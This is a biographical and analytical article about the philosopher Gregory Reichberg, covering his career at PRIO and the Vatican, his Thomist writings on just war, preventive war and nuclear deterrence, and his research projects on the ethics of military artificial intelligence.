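# Gregory M. Reichberg: career, writings on just war, and work on military artificial intelligence

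## Who is Gregory Reichberg, and what posts has Reichberg held?

Gregory M. Reichberg is a philosopher in the tradition of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and a research professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). His main field is just war theory, which concerns when war is morally permissible and how it may be fought. He takes part in debates on artificial intelligence because armed forces now use AI in decisions about whom and what to attack. Just war thinkers have long held that such decisions belong to the conscience and judgment of soldiers and commanders.

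### France, Emory and the ethics of knowing

Reichberg studied in France at the Centre Indépendant de Recherche Philosophique, earned a master's degree at the University of Toulouse, and became a doctoral candidate at Emory University in Atlanta. These details come from an author's note, dating from his student years, on Religion Online, a web library of theological writing. His doctorate was in philosophy, with a dissertation in 1990.

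In *Moral Choice in the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1990), Reichberg asked whether people can be morally responsible for the way they think. He was concerned with the use of reason itself, rather than the familiar question of how reason should guide action. He asked whether someone can pursue knowledge well or badly in a moral sense, and whether the pursuit makes that person better or worse. He argued that ancient and medieval philosophers took such questions for granted, but that modern ones have mostly dropped them.

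We hold people responsible for what they choose, so an ethics of knowing only makes sense if thinking is in some way chosen. But good thinking depends on objective criteria, and a person who believes whatever they want to believe is thinking badly. Reichberg resolved this difficulty with a distinction he found in Aquinas between the "exercise" of an act, which is whether someone performs it at all, and its "specification", which is what the act is about and what settles its content. A mathematician can choose whether to work on a proof, but cannot choose whether the proof is valid. On Reichberg's reading, the exercise of thought is always voluntary, while its specification rests on things the will does not control.

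Two kinds of virtue are therefore needed. The intellectual virtues direct reason well towards its objects. A moral virtue, which Aquinas called *studiositas*, governs how the will uses reason, including what we turn our minds to and with what care. Reichberg kept returning to this second virtue. The Asian Cultural Documentation Center's list of his publications from 1999 to 2011 includes "Studiositas, the Virtue of Attention" (1999), and *Toward a Thomistic Theory of Attention* (Reichberg, 2024) offers what he describes as the first systematic study of attention in Aquinas's writings. Thomism is the philosophy and theology that develop Aquinas's thought.

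Reichberg's other early work was on similar subjects. *Contextualizing Theoretical Reason* compares the postmodern claim that reason always belongs to a particular person, group, time or place with Aquinas's view that theoretical reason is fully suited only to timeless and universal truths. Reichberg published a study of moral evil in Aquinas, in French, in Toulouse in 2001, and an English article on the subject in 2002. Reichberg's chapter *The Intellectual Virtues (Ia IIae, qq. 57–58)* also appeared in 2002. The numbers in its title refer to the part of Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* that deals, among other things, with prudence (*phronesis* in Greek), the acquired ability to judge rightly what to do in a particular situation. Aquinas held that prudence requires good desires as well as knowledge, so a clever person with bad aims does not have it.

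Reichberg trained in moral psychology, the study of how will, desire and judgment produce action, which is an unusual background for someone who now writes about weapons. His published biographies list no training in law, strategy or computer science.

Reichberg began teaching in American philosophy departments, at Fordham University in New York and the Catholic University of America in Washington. The biographies list both posts without years. He probably held them between his dissertation and his move to Norway, which he dated to 1997 when interviewed by Srimal Fernando for *The Norwegian Research School on Peace and Conflict* (2015). Fernando also lists an adjunct, or part-time, position at New York University.

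### The move to PRIO

Reichberg joined PRIO in 1998. Henrik Syse, the institute's first philosopher and later Reichberg's most frequent co-author, told Trond Bakkevig in an interview that he had recommended Reichberg to Dan Smith, then PRIO's director. Syse had got to know Reichberg through Torstein Tollefsen, who teaches medieval philosophy at the University of Oslo. Smith had recently started a project on international ethics and the ethics of war, with funds from the Norwegian Ministry of Defence. According to Syse, Smith saw the Balkan wars of the 1990s as a moral crisis for Europe, and thought that politicians debating armed intervention were having a moral argument but lacked the language to do it well.

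Reichberg's turn to the study of war owed a good deal to circumstance. PRIO had an opening for people who could say whether old ideas about just war helped with current conflicts, and Reichberg knew the work of one of the main thinkers behind those ideas very well. The change was gradual. In 1999 and 2000 he and Syse were already publishing on just war thinking, first applied to business and then to the protection of nature in wartime, but he published his articles on moral evil and the intellectual virtues later.

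PRIO dates from 1959. Under the statutes adopted by PRIO (2024), it is an autonomous non-profit foundation, independent of ideological, political and national interests, that researches the conditions for peaceful relations between nations, groups and individuals. It chooses its own projects, must publish its results, and grants its staff full freedom of expression. Most of its funding is tied to individual projects. In an older description of its finances, PRIO names the Research Council of Norway, government ministries and the European Commission among its main funders. Both its independence and its funding are relevant to assessing Reichberg's views on weapons, because a defence ministry has paid for some of its work on military ethics, including the project that first brought Syse there.

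PRIO is not a pacifist institution. Syse told Bakkevig that he could study the ethics of war there from a non-pacifist point of view, and that Reichberg came for the same reasons. For some years the two ran a seminar on military ethics that grew to include the Norwegian Military Academy, bringing retired generals and serving army officers together with longtime members of PRIO. Reichberg has therefore discussed military ethics with soldiers since long before AI became the topic. The philosophers remained a minority among PRIO's social scientists, and Syse reports their standing joke that they fully understand less than half of what appears in the *Journal of Peace Research*, one of the institute's journals.

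The *Journal of Military Ethics*, which is closer to Reichberg's interests, also had its editors at PRIO. He and Syse edited issues of the journal in 2004 and 2006. The Carnegie Council, an American organisation for ethics in international affairs, lists him as an associate editor in a biography accompanying a 2018 podcast.

### Cyprus and the Middle East

Reichberg led PRIO's Ethics, Norms and Identities Programme before he left Oslo for a more practical job. He directed the PRIO Cyprus Centre in Nicosia from 2009 to 2012, according to his PRIO profile. When PRIO announced his appointment, it also announced that his predecessor, Arne Strand, was returning home after two and a half years. Harry Tzimitras, an international lawyer, succeeded Reichberg on 1 September 2012, according to PRIO.

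Cyprus is divided between a Greek Cypriot south and a Turkish Cypriot north, and the Green Line between them runs through Nicosia. The PRIO Cyprus Centre has its main office on the southern side, within walking distance of the crossing points, and another in the UN buffer zone. Since 2005 it has given Cypriots from both sides a place to meet and argue, and its researchers come from both communities. As director, Reichberg coordinated this research and dialogue. He told Fernando that the centre's task was to provide "fact based Research and analysis to support a political settlement". He kept publishing on Aquinas while director, including articles in 2010 on military prudence and on courage in battle.

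Reichberg has led dialogue activities involving Iran, Iraq and Lebanon, according to two short biographies, New York Encounter's *Gregory M. Reichberg* and Gibbons Institute's *Gregory M. Reichberg, Ph.D*. Both mention this work in a single sentence, without giving dates or participants, so there is little basis for judging what the talks achieved.

Some related activity is better documented in the news archive on PRIO's *Gregory M. Reichberg* page. The archive includes a conference on young people and active citizenship in Iraq, which PRIO helped to organise in Kyrenia, northern Cyprus, in February 2018. It also includes a November 2022 brief on how threats and sanctions in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme affected trust between the parties and their sense of being treated fairly. The brief is research about dialogue rather than a record of it, and belongs to a PRIO project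 on the ethics of peace negotiations and mediation.

Syse told Bakkevig that he and Reichberg travelled to Jerusalem in the summer of 2014, just before a war in Gaza started, to present an anthology of religious texts on war in both the eastern and the western parts of the city. They argued that if you find something in your own tradition that furthers peace and makes you proud, you can be sure that others have something similar in theirs. Likewise, whatever repels you in another religion's texts is probably in your own too.

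### The Research School and university posts

After his time in Cyprus, Reichberg became head of the Research School on Peace and Conflict in Oslo. His PRIO profile dates this post to 2012–2020, but PRIO's announcement of the appointment gave the starting date as 1 January 2013. The announcement is better evidence for the start date; the profile may count from the year he returned from Nicosia.

PRIO, the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology set up the school as a consortium in 2011. It offers doctoral students from Norway and abroad intensive courses, normally three to five days long, on research methods and current issues in the study of conflict. It charges no fees and awards no degrees of its own. According to the Research School on Peace and Conflict's *About the School* page, it became a national research school in 2013, with Research Council funding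 until 2021. Reichberg thus led the school for nearly all of the funded period. Students came from political science, anthropology, sociology, law and religious studies, the disciplines he told Fernando had a stake in the subject.

Reichberg also held part-time university positions. He was already an adjunct professor in the University of Oslo's department of political science when he took over the school, and he still used the title after 2017, when Cambridge University Press' *Gregory M. Reichberg* page described him as the author of an award-winning book on Aquinas and war. He supervised doctoral work, including Helene Christiansen Ingierd's thesis on the moral responsibility of peacekeepers, submitted in Oslo in 2010. He also held an adjunct position in philosophy at the MF Norwegian School of Theology, Religion and Society in Oslo, but his biographies do not give the dates.

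### The Vatican roles

Pope Francis appointed Reichberg to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences (PASS), a Vatican body of scholars, in March 2016, and the appointment was confirmed in June, as PRIO reported. John Paul II had founded the academy in 1994 to promote the study of the social sciences, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Francis names Jeffrey Sachs to pontifical academy* (2021). The Church also wanted help in developing its social doctrine, its teaching on political and economic life, as the University of Notre Dame's *Vittorio Hösle* notice explains.

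PASS has between 20 and 40 members. The existing members elect new ones for their competence, contributions to the social sciences and moral integrity, while seeking a balance of disciplines and regions, and the pope then appoints them. Members take part in the academy's sessions at the Casina Pio IV, a villa in the Vatican, and the academy publishes their papers and deliberations. They may also propose candidates and subjects for future work, which is useful to a member who wants the academy to take up a particular topic. Exaudi's *Jeffrey Sachs Named to Academy Social Sciences* sets out these rules. Reichberg has taken a leading part in organising the academy's conferences.

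In his second Vatican role, Reichberg was a consultor to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a department of the Roman Curia, the Church's central administration. The dicastery deals with migration, health care, economic justice, the environment and disarmament. Its members oversee its work and help set its agenda, while consultors advise it, comment on draft documents and help with conferences. PRIO described Reichberg at the time as one of eighteen consultors from around the world and the only one from Scandinavia, with a brief that covered disarmament, the ethics of new military technologies and wider questions of war and peace. The consultors first met in late June 2021, online because of the pandemic.

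Sources differ on when Reichberg's term as a consultor to the dicastery began. PRIO's profile gives the term as 2020–2025, but in August 2021 PRIO wrote that the pope had made the appointment "last January", and the Institute for Human Ecology at the Catholic University of America also dates it to 2021. A similar appointment suggests how both dates could be right. Renato Lima de Oliveira, the head of a Catholic charity, became a member of the same dicastery that winter. The news came out in January 2021, but Chento (2021), in *Pope Francis appoints the President General of the Society of Saint Vincent*, reports that the letter of appointment was dated 11 November 2020 and set a five-year term. If Reichberg's letter was sent in the same round, he would have been a consultor from late 2020, heard or announced the news in January, and finished in late 2025. This is an inference from another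 person's letter, and that person was appointed as a member rather than a consultor, but it fits every date on record.

Reichberg's role as a consultor to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development appears to have ended. Consultors serve five-year terms, according to the dicastery's *The Holy Father appoints new Consultors to the Dicastery* (2026). Reichberg is neither among the twelve whom Pope Leo XIV appointed in August 2026, named in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 18.08.2026* (2026), nor on the full list of consultors that the dicastery now publishes.

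Reichberg also advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations in Geneva, according to his undated New York Encounter biography, though PRIO does not list the role in its profile of him. The post would put him close to the diplomacy on his subject, because states meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapon systems under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Once someone has activated them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human decision.

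## What does Reichberg argue about the ethics of war?

Reichberg's advice to the Vatican and his work on weapons both draw on just war theory, which has two sets of principles. The principles of *jus ad bellum* govern the resort to war. For example, a state must have a just cause and may fight only as a last resort. Those of *jus in bello* govern conduct within a war, and *The Paradox of a Just War*, from Saint Mary's College of California, lists them as discrimination and proportionality. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and keep their use of force in proportion to what they hope to achieve. A country with the right to defend itself against invasion can still fight wrongly, for instance by bombing the invader's cities.

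In an undated interview with Five Books for Catholics, *the ethics of war*, Reichberg recalled that during the First Gulf War, when he taught at the Catholic University of America, his dean asked him to discuss the American-led intervention on the radio in the light of Aquinas. He had never looked into just war theory, was "paralysed with fear", and found a way to avoid the discussion. He began to study the subject seriously only after he came to Norway.

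### Aquinas on war and charity

Aquinas's main discussion of war takes up about two and a half pages of the *Summa Theologiae*. Augustine had written on the subject eight centuries earlier, and the canon lawyer Gratian had organized Augustine's remarks, but Aquinas was the first to reduce them to a few principles. War can be just if it meets three conditions. A legitimate authority must wage it, which rules out private wars. It must have a just cause, which requires some wrong on the other side. Those who fight must also have a right intention, which means seeking peace or some other good and not acting from cruelty or greed.

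Almost every later account of just war refers to this formula. In *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace*, Reichberg (2017) argues that its brevity has led to conflicting interpretations, which should be resolved by reading it alongside everything else Aquinas wrote on peace and war, including his commentaries on the Bible. Reichberg's main complaint is that commentators have read the formula apart from the discussion of peace around it.

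Aquinas discussed war under charity, the love of God and neighbour, rather than justice. He held that charity produces joy, peace and mercy, and then went through the sins that destroy peace, from discord in the heart to quarrelling in speech to acts such as schism, brawling and war. The *Summa* therefore introduces war as a sin, but Aquinas asked whether it is always one, and the three conditions are part of his answer. Reichberg thinks their purpose is to show that some wars are unjust and that waging an unjust war is a very grave sin.

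Reichberg argues that if Aquinas had discussed war under justice, punishment would have become the main theme. Aquinas discussed it under charity instead, where a just war is a way to protect or restore a peace that someone else has already broken. In *The Irony of Just War*, O'Driscoll (2018) concludes from this that war can sometimes be justified, but is always a symptom of an earlier political failure and should never be celebrated.

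Reichberg takes the same approach to the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells his followers to turn the other cheek. He reads Aquinas's commentary on Matthew as setting out a division of labour that leaves the use of force to the civil authorities. He also recommends the twentieth-century Thomist Jacques Maritain, who gave non-violent means priority over armed force in Christian political action, and Charles Journet, who thought a Christian holy war was a contradiction in terms.

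In *Thomas Aquinas on Military Prudence*, Reichberg (2010) points out that Aquinas classed military command under prudence, not as an art or a science. Military prudence is the ability to judge rightly in war, in the service of the common good. If command were an art or a science, it would be a morally neutral skill with victory as its only aim, and a brilliant general in an unjust war would lack nothing as a general. Reichberg calls military prudence an "inner compass" that is most useful amid the uncertainty and confusion of battle, and he later argued that machines cannot have it.

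### The book's reception

The publisher's page dates *Thomas Aquinas on war and peace* to 13 October 2016, though PRIO lists it under 2017. *Choice*, an American review magazine for libraries, named it an Outstanding Academic Title for 2017. O'Driscoll called it one of the past decade's best books on the ethics of war, but warned that it "is not easy reading".

O'Driscoll was most impressed by how the second half connects medieval arguments to current ones. One example is the moral equality of combatants, the idea that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in battle, whichever side has the just cause. Much of modern international law assumes it. The American philosopher Michael Walzer defends the idea, but Jeff McMahan, one of his leading critics, rejects it. McMahan believes his view is closer to the classical just war thinkers' view, and Reichberg agrees. McMahan argues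 that leaders would find unjust wars harder to start if enough soldiers refused to fight in them.

Davis makes the most searching criticism of the book in a review also titled *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace*. Davis thinks the first half is the best account so far of why charity and the other virtues matter to Aquinas's theory, but has two objections to the book.

One criticism is that Reichberg reads later legal ideas into Aquinas, especially in the second half of the book. Reichberg asks whether Aquinas saw just war as punishment of the guilty or as a way of enforcing liability for harm, and concludes that his position is ambiguous. Davis replies that the ambiguity arises only if we bring in the vocabulary of later lawyers such as Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. According to Davis, Aquinas shared Aristotle's view that justice means giving each person their due. Davis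 seems right about Aquinas's own concerns, but the question is still worth asking, because anyone who wants to apply Aquinas today has to decide whether a state must be guilty, or only responsible for some harm, before others may attack it.

Davis also objects that Reichberg treats just war as too regrettable. Aquinas praised the military orders, whose members fought to protect their neighbours and serve God, and Davis takes this to suggest that a just war can be an act of charity. Reichberg says only that Aquinas never calls just war an act of charity in the question on war. Reichberg's reading, in which Aquinas is less enthusiastic about just war, is much easier to reconcile with the views of recent popes.

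Reichberg has also co-edited three collections on the ethics of war, which PRIO lists on his profile. *The Ethics of War* (2006) brings together classic and contemporary readings. *World Religions and Norms of War* (2009) and *Religion, War, and Ethics* (2014) also cover traditions beyond Christianity. The 2014 volume is a sourcebook of religious texts and probably the anthology he and Syse took to Jerusalem that summer.

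### Preventive war and the attacks on Iran

Preventive war is war begun to stop a threat that may arise later. Reichberg studied it in a PRIO project from March 2005 to February 2007, and wrote the article "Preventive War in Classical Just War Theory" for the *Journal of the History of International Law*. The 2017 book also has a chapter on it.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2025) explains in *Preventive war and the U.S. attack on Iran* that Reichberg contrasts two traditions in that chapter. Natural law thinkers, among them Aquinas, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria and Grotius, held that the same moral law binds states and individuals. They ruled out preventive war because nobody may harm a person or a country for a wrong it has not yet done. Realists such as Alberico Gentili and Francis Bacon thought that states live in something closer to a lawless state of nature, and were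 more willing to allow preventive war.

Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer who drew on both traditions, allowed preventive war under strict conditions. The other state must be able to threaten the attacker's existence, must intend to do so, and must have shown signs of wrongdoing. The attacker must also have sought guarantees of its safety and failed to get them.

Reichberg (2025) applied the natural law argument to Iran in the *National Catholic Reporter* on 1 July 2025, a week after a ceasefire ended the fighting between Israel, the United States and Iran. He relied on Grotius and began by arguing that just cause is the first criterion to apply. Without it, he argued, meeting the other criteria, such as last resort and proportionality, can at best make a wrong less bad.

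Grotius accepted defence against an attack that is under way or imminent as a just cause for war. He did not accept defence against an attack that might come at some unknown date, because the other side has not yet done anything wrong and justice does not allow punishment in advance. A state that strikes anyway is acting on fear alone. If fear were enough to justify war, every state would have a reason to strike its rivals first. Reichberg's example is Sparta, which attacked Athens before Athens could grow too strong. Sparta won, but the long war did great damage to both cities.

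Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later by bombing nuclear sites. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had called a nuclear-armed Iran an "existential threat". Reichberg argued that this justification depended on a series of what-ifs about what Iran might one day be able to do. He therefore considered the attacks preventive and without just cause. He also said the bombing might lead Iran to abandon its official opposition to nuclear weapons and race to build one.

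Feser agrees that preventive war is always wrong, but thinks Israel's attack was pre-emptive, meaning that it forestalled an attack already in preparation. He argues that Iran had been in a state of war with Israel for years, had repeatedly threatened to destroy it, and was trying to acquire weapons that would make this possible, so Israel was stopping an attack in its earliest stages. He does not extend the argument to the United States, whose existence Iran could not threaten and whose help Israel did not strictly need.

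Feser concedes that Iran was not preparing a specific nuclear attack, since it had no nuclear weapons. If hostility and a weapons programme are enough to count as the start of an attack, then most of what Grotius wanted to forbid would count as "pre-emptive". Sparta could have made much the same argument about Athens. Feser's claim that the two countries were already at war is stronger, and Reichberg's article does not address it. A state already under attack does not start a war by striking its enemy's weapons. To settle this, Reichberg would have to say whether years of threats and intermittent violence amount to a war, and whether such a war would justify strikes on a nuclear programme.

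According to an article in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, classical thinkers, including Aquinas and Grotius, believed a state could justly use force first in response to a wrong already done, as well as in self-defence. Some people have argued, for example, that the Allies would have had good reason to attack Germany in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in violation of a treaty. Reichberg's case against preventive war leaves this possibility open, because it rules out only attacks on those who have done no wrong.

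The question arose again when the United States attacked Iran in 2026. PBS's *Just war has guided Catholic thinking on conflict for centuries* reports that President Trump spoke of preventing future threats, while Pentagon officials told Congress that the threat from Iran was not imminent. Such a justification would fail Reichberg's test, though he does not appear to have commented publicly on that war.

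### Nuclear deterrence

Reichberg also objects to nuclear deterrence, which opponents of preventive war often recommend as an alternative. In the Five Books for Catholics interview, he said he could not see how anyone could use a nuclear weapon and still respect discrimination and proportionality. His chapter "Philosophical Debate on Deterrence" appeared in 2023 in *Forbidden*, a book about Pope Francis's condemnation of nuclear weapons.

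Possession is a harder question, because a state may keep nuclear weapons in the hope of never using them. John Paul II allowed states to keep them for the time being, provided they made good-faith efforts towards full disarmament. Reichberg argues that they have not made those efforts, so the permission no longer holds. He therefore supports Francis's teaching, from 2017 onwards, that merely having nuclear weapons is wrong. He adds that this does not oblige the United States or any other country to disarm alone.

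It is not clear that he can consistently hold both views. If possession is wrong, a government with nuclear weapons would seem to have a duty to give them up, whatever its rivals do. If Reichberg replied that the nuclear states have a joint duty to negotiate, each could keep its weapons during the talks, which is close to the temporary permission he thinks has expired.

### Just war in Catholic teaching

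Reichberg has long been interested in whether the popes have moved away from Aquinas. He raised the question in *Discontinuity in Catholic Just War Teaching?* (2012) and returned to it after Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical (a major teaching letter), *Fratelli tutti*. In a footnote to the encyclical, Francis wrote that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's idea of just war.

Reichberg (2024), in *The Doctrinal Status of Just War in the Contemporary Teaching*, compares Francis with Aquinas and asks whether they disagree in substance or only in words. Both treat war as a sinful violation of peace, but they seem to disagree about whether "just war" can have a positive meaning. To answer this, Reichberg examines the practice of earlier popes, who have avoided the expression in official documents since the mid-twentieth century, and the letter by Augustine that Francis cites.

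In the interview, Reichberg concluded that Francis's choice of words was nothing new, since popes have long preferred to speak of "legitimate defence". Augustine's letter was addressed to a Roman with a military background and borrowed that reader's language about the glory of courage in battle. Reichberg thinks Francis was rejecting this glorification of war. Francis also disliked the phrase "just war" because it suggests that justice prevails in war, when terrible things happen even in wars with a good cause. Aquinas knew this too, and used the phrase because it was customary. The one change of substance Reichberg admits is that Francis was more reluctant than his predecessors to endorse armed intervention to protect civilians.

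Two articles in the same issue of *Studies in Christian Ethics* show why the choice of words might matter. In *Just War and Judgment in Fratelli Tutti* (2024), Joseph Capizzi argues that the popes have had trouble speaking clearly about cases such as the invasion of Ukraine because they no longer treat war as something that can serve legitimate political ends. Lisa Sowle Cahill takes nearly the opposite view in *Just War as a Theory, Just Peace as a Virtue* (2024). She argues that a war that is just in theory always leads to unjust violence in practice, because the institutions that wage it encourage escalation and adapt the theory to accommodate it. Reichberg's study of what popes and saints meant does not answer Cahill's objection, which is about the theory's effects in practice.

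### Leo XIV's statement

Pope Leo XIV went further than Francis in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which the Vatican published on 25 May 2026. In paragraph 192, reproduced by CCJR (2026), an association of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, he writes that just war theory "is now outdated" and "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war". He leaves intact "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". A footnote cites Francis's warning against reading the right of defence so broadly that it covers "preventive" attacks.

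Reichberg responded within a week, in an interview published on 31 May by Katolsk.no (2026), the website of the Catholic Church in Norway. He said that the outdated idea is the "war of choice", in which a state that believes others have violated its rights goes to war to settle the dispute. The idea was common in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when there was no international body to turn to. Pius XII called it out of date in 1944, and the UN Charter followed in 1945. Reichberg also recalled a Catholic archbishop who told him that just war was a thing of the past. When Reichberg replied that Ukraine was fighting one, the archbishop said that this was defense, not war.

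The best evidence for this interpretation is in the encyclical. Leo says that states may use force only as a last resort and must distinguish combatants from non-combatants. These are just war criteria, so he can hardly think they are obsolete. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* makes the same point and adds that the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, calls its conditions for legitimate defence the traditional elements of just war doctrine. Chicago's Cardinal Blase Cupich, a close ally of the pope, told Reuters that Leo was concerned about how world leaders had used the theory to justify going to war (The Express Tribune, 2026).

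Others think that Leo meant what he wrote. Spadaro (2026), in *The “Just War” and the Recent Popes*, argues that just war theory eroded gradually, beginning with Pius XII and ending with Leo's "explicit move beyond it". Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* also describes a departure from tradition, but with regret. McCarthy (2026), in *7 reasons to consider moving on from just war theory*, gives a reason to welcome the change that is close to Cahill's, arguing that the possibility of a just war makes people more likely to pursue one and less likely to treat it as a last resort.

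Reichberg is right that the criteria survive, but his explanation does not account for Leo calling the theory itself outdated, rather than just one kind of war. Reichberg's account of Francis's footnote does not explain this either, because Leo was complaining about misuse of the theory, not the glorification of courage.

If the *Commonweal* article is right, the "war of choice" is also older than Reichberg's account suggests, because Aquinas allowed a state to start a war in response to a serious wrong. John XXIII wrote in 1963 that it no longer made sense to see war as a fit way "to repair the violation of justice". Katolsk.no quotes this passage in support of Reichberg's interpretation, but the passage seems to reject part of what Aquinas taught as well as the looser doctrines of the nineteenth century. The popes have kept the tests for a just war while reducing the number of wars that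 could meet them.

The difference is greatest when a government wants to use force to protect people in another country. Reichberg told Katolsk.no that nobody intervened to stop the killing in Rwanda because the threshold for using force was "simply too high". The strictest definition of self-defence would not obviously cover such an intervention.

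## How did a scholar of just war come to work on military AI?

By 2019 Reichberg had been writing about the ethics of war for two decades. He does not appear to have said in print why he then took up artificial intelligence, so any explanation has to be inferred from the dates of his projects and the people and questions he chose. These suggest that he built on his membership in a Vatican academy that was becoming interested in AI and on his long-standing concern with how soldiers judge what to do.

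### The Vatican conference and its book

PASS and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, its sister body for the natural sciences, held a conference on robotics, AI and humanity at the Casina Pio IV on 16 and 17 May 2019. Gomes (2019) reports in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence* that the organisers wanted a fuller picture of technologies that people had mostly studied one sector at a time. The programme covered war, medicine, jobs and farming. The Academy of Sciences had already held meetings on AI in December 2016 and March 2018, so Reichberg did not have to persuade the Vatican that the subject mattered.

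One participant, Angela Kane of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, called for regulation of AI in several fields, including against lethal autonomous weapons, according to VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019). Reichberg and his fellow editors drew on the conference's concluding statement in their introduction to the book that followed. They wrote that military AI should strengthen soldiers' moral judgment, and that fear of losing an arms race did not excuse skipping safety research. They also held that nobody should deploy unsupervised lethal autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future.

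Reichberg edited the book *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (Springer, 2021) with the economist Joachim von Braun, the sociologist Margaret Archer and Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo. Its contributors disagree about how much robots could be like people. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his co-authors argue that a machine with the right kinds of information processing would behave as if it were conscious, while the philosopher Markus Gabriel thinks robots could not be conscious. Sánchez Sorondo regards robots as instruments without a soul. Archer argues that people and robots could be friends.

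Three chapters deal with war. One surveys the robots that armed forces already use, another is about whether AI would make nuclear deterrence more or less stable, and the third, by Reichberg and Syse, reviews the moral debate over autonomous weapons.

The book shares several contributors with Reichberg's first large AI project at PRIO, "Warring with Machines". PRIO lists project members Reichberg, Syse and Frank Pasquale, a law professor who wrote on finance, among the book's authors. Bruce Swett, lead author of the chapter on battlefield robots, also belonged to the project and worked for the American arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman.

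The conference in Rome may not have led to the project. PRIO's news archive dates the announcement of the grant to 18 December 2019, seven months after the conference. But researchers apply for such grants months in advance, so Reichberg may have had the project in mind before the conference.

### Warring with Machines

PRIO's *Warring with Machines* project ran from January 2020 to December 2023 on a grant from the Research Council of Norway. It focused on the people who serve alongside AI systems at every level of command. Machines were taking over functions that only humans used to perform, and the researchers wanted to know how those people could remain clearly responsible for what happened. They planned to write moral guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, for use in military training and in the design of the technology.

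This emphasis was unusual because, as Reichberg observed in *AI Applications in the Military Domain*, a talk at the German armed forces' university in Munich, ethicists had concentrated on systems meant to replace human decision-makers. PRIO shared his emphasis when it introduced a podcast with Reichberg and the military ethicist Shannon French, which Case Western Reserve University (2021) announced that April. PRIO's *The Human Choices of Artificial Intelligence at War* suggests that we should worry more about the humans than about the machines that films such as *Terminator* make us fear.

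The project's framework was virtue ethics, which starts from stable traits of character such as courage and prudence. This is the clearest link to Reichberg's earlier work, in which he argued, following Aquinas, that military command depends on prudence and is more than a technical skill. That view naturally raises the question of what happens to a commander's prudence when he or she relies on software for part of the thinking. The link is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the project's full title includes "the Relevance of Virtue Ethics".

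Reichberg had discussed ethics with Norwegian officers for years, and the new project brought in many more people from military institutions. Its partners included the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership and universities in Oslo, Agder, Munich and Notre Dame, Indiana. Individual members came from West Point, the US Air Force Academy and the US Naval War College. The Norwegian Defence University College ran the part on cyber operations. Its *Warring with Machines* describes this part as a study of ethical issues for the people who use AI tools in such operations.

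The group held a conference in Kolkata in March 2022 and a workshop in Rome that October. Between the two events, Reichberg and Syse spoke at the Naval Academy's annual McCain Conference, which the Stockdale Center organised in association with the project. There Reichberg was talking to people who could change how armed forces use AI. Other speakers listed by PRIO (2022) included the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and AI ethics officers from the US Army and Air Force.

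Many of the papers from these meetings appeared in a collection in the journal *Frontiers in Big Data*. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Helkala, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) introduces the collection. The contributors took different positions on autonomous weapons. One proposed a form of collective responsibility for cases where no individual seems to be to blame for what a weapon has done. Another set out criteria under which using such weapons could respect human dignity, while a third argued that developers should take the public's revulsion seriously. Another paper, on soldiers whose bodies or brains are connected to AI, raised the problem of how they would return to civilian life.

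### Deskilling as a problem of institutions

Sigurd Hovd's doctoral thesis probably did the most to develop the project's central idea. Reichberg was Hovd's adviser at PRIO, and Hovd defended the thesis on 11 October 2024. One of its four articles is about ethical deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through reliance on machines.

According to PRIO's *Tools of War and Virtue*, Hovd argues that soldiers reason morally through their roles in an institution, and can act well only if those roles serve the common good for which the institution exists. Armed forces that adopt AI will have to reorganise extensively, and may create roles that no longer fit that purpose. Even a conscientious officer will then find it hard to act well. Hovd thinks the main danger of deskilling comes from this reorganisation, more than from officers getting less practice at choosing targets when software does it for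 them.

This is partly a criticism of the project Hovd worked on. PRIO had described the virtues as "inward capabilities", whereas Hovd argues against treating moral agency as something individuals have on their own. If he is right, better ethics training would not be enough to prevent deskilling. It would also be necessary to examine how the force divides its work and who still has the authority and time to question a machine's recommendations.

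### Work for the Ministry of Defence

While Warring with Machines was under way, Reichberg led two shorter projects for the Norwegian Ministry of Defence. PRIO's *Algor-ethics in the Emerging Battlespace* ran from December 2020 to April 2021. It mapped the AI tools available to soldiers, from autonomous weapons to systems that let a commander survey a whole battlefield in real time, and assessed the ethical problems of each type. It also compared the main countries involved, including China, India and Israel.

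The second project was PRIO's *Digital Competence for Defense (DigiComp)*, which ran from November 2021 to October 2022. The researchers asked which digital skills Norway's armed forces lacked, whether their digital training included enough ethics, and how the technology would affect decisions in the chain of command. PRIO worked on it with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics.

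The resulting report found that Norway's military was rapidly becoming a digital force. It recommended a national advisory forum on the ethics of military AI, and ethical reflection at every stage from designing a technology to training its users. The war in Ukraine made this more pressing. PRIO mentions the threat of unmanned attacks on undersea infrastructure and of satellite-guided attacks on places that are hard to defend, such as Finnmark and Svalbard in the far north.

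The ministry held a seminar on the report in Oslo on 6 September 2023. Officers, defence officials and representatives of the arms manufacturer Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace attended. Reichberg said that Norway could take "a key European role in setting normative standards for military AI". It is unclear whether the ministry ever set up the forum.

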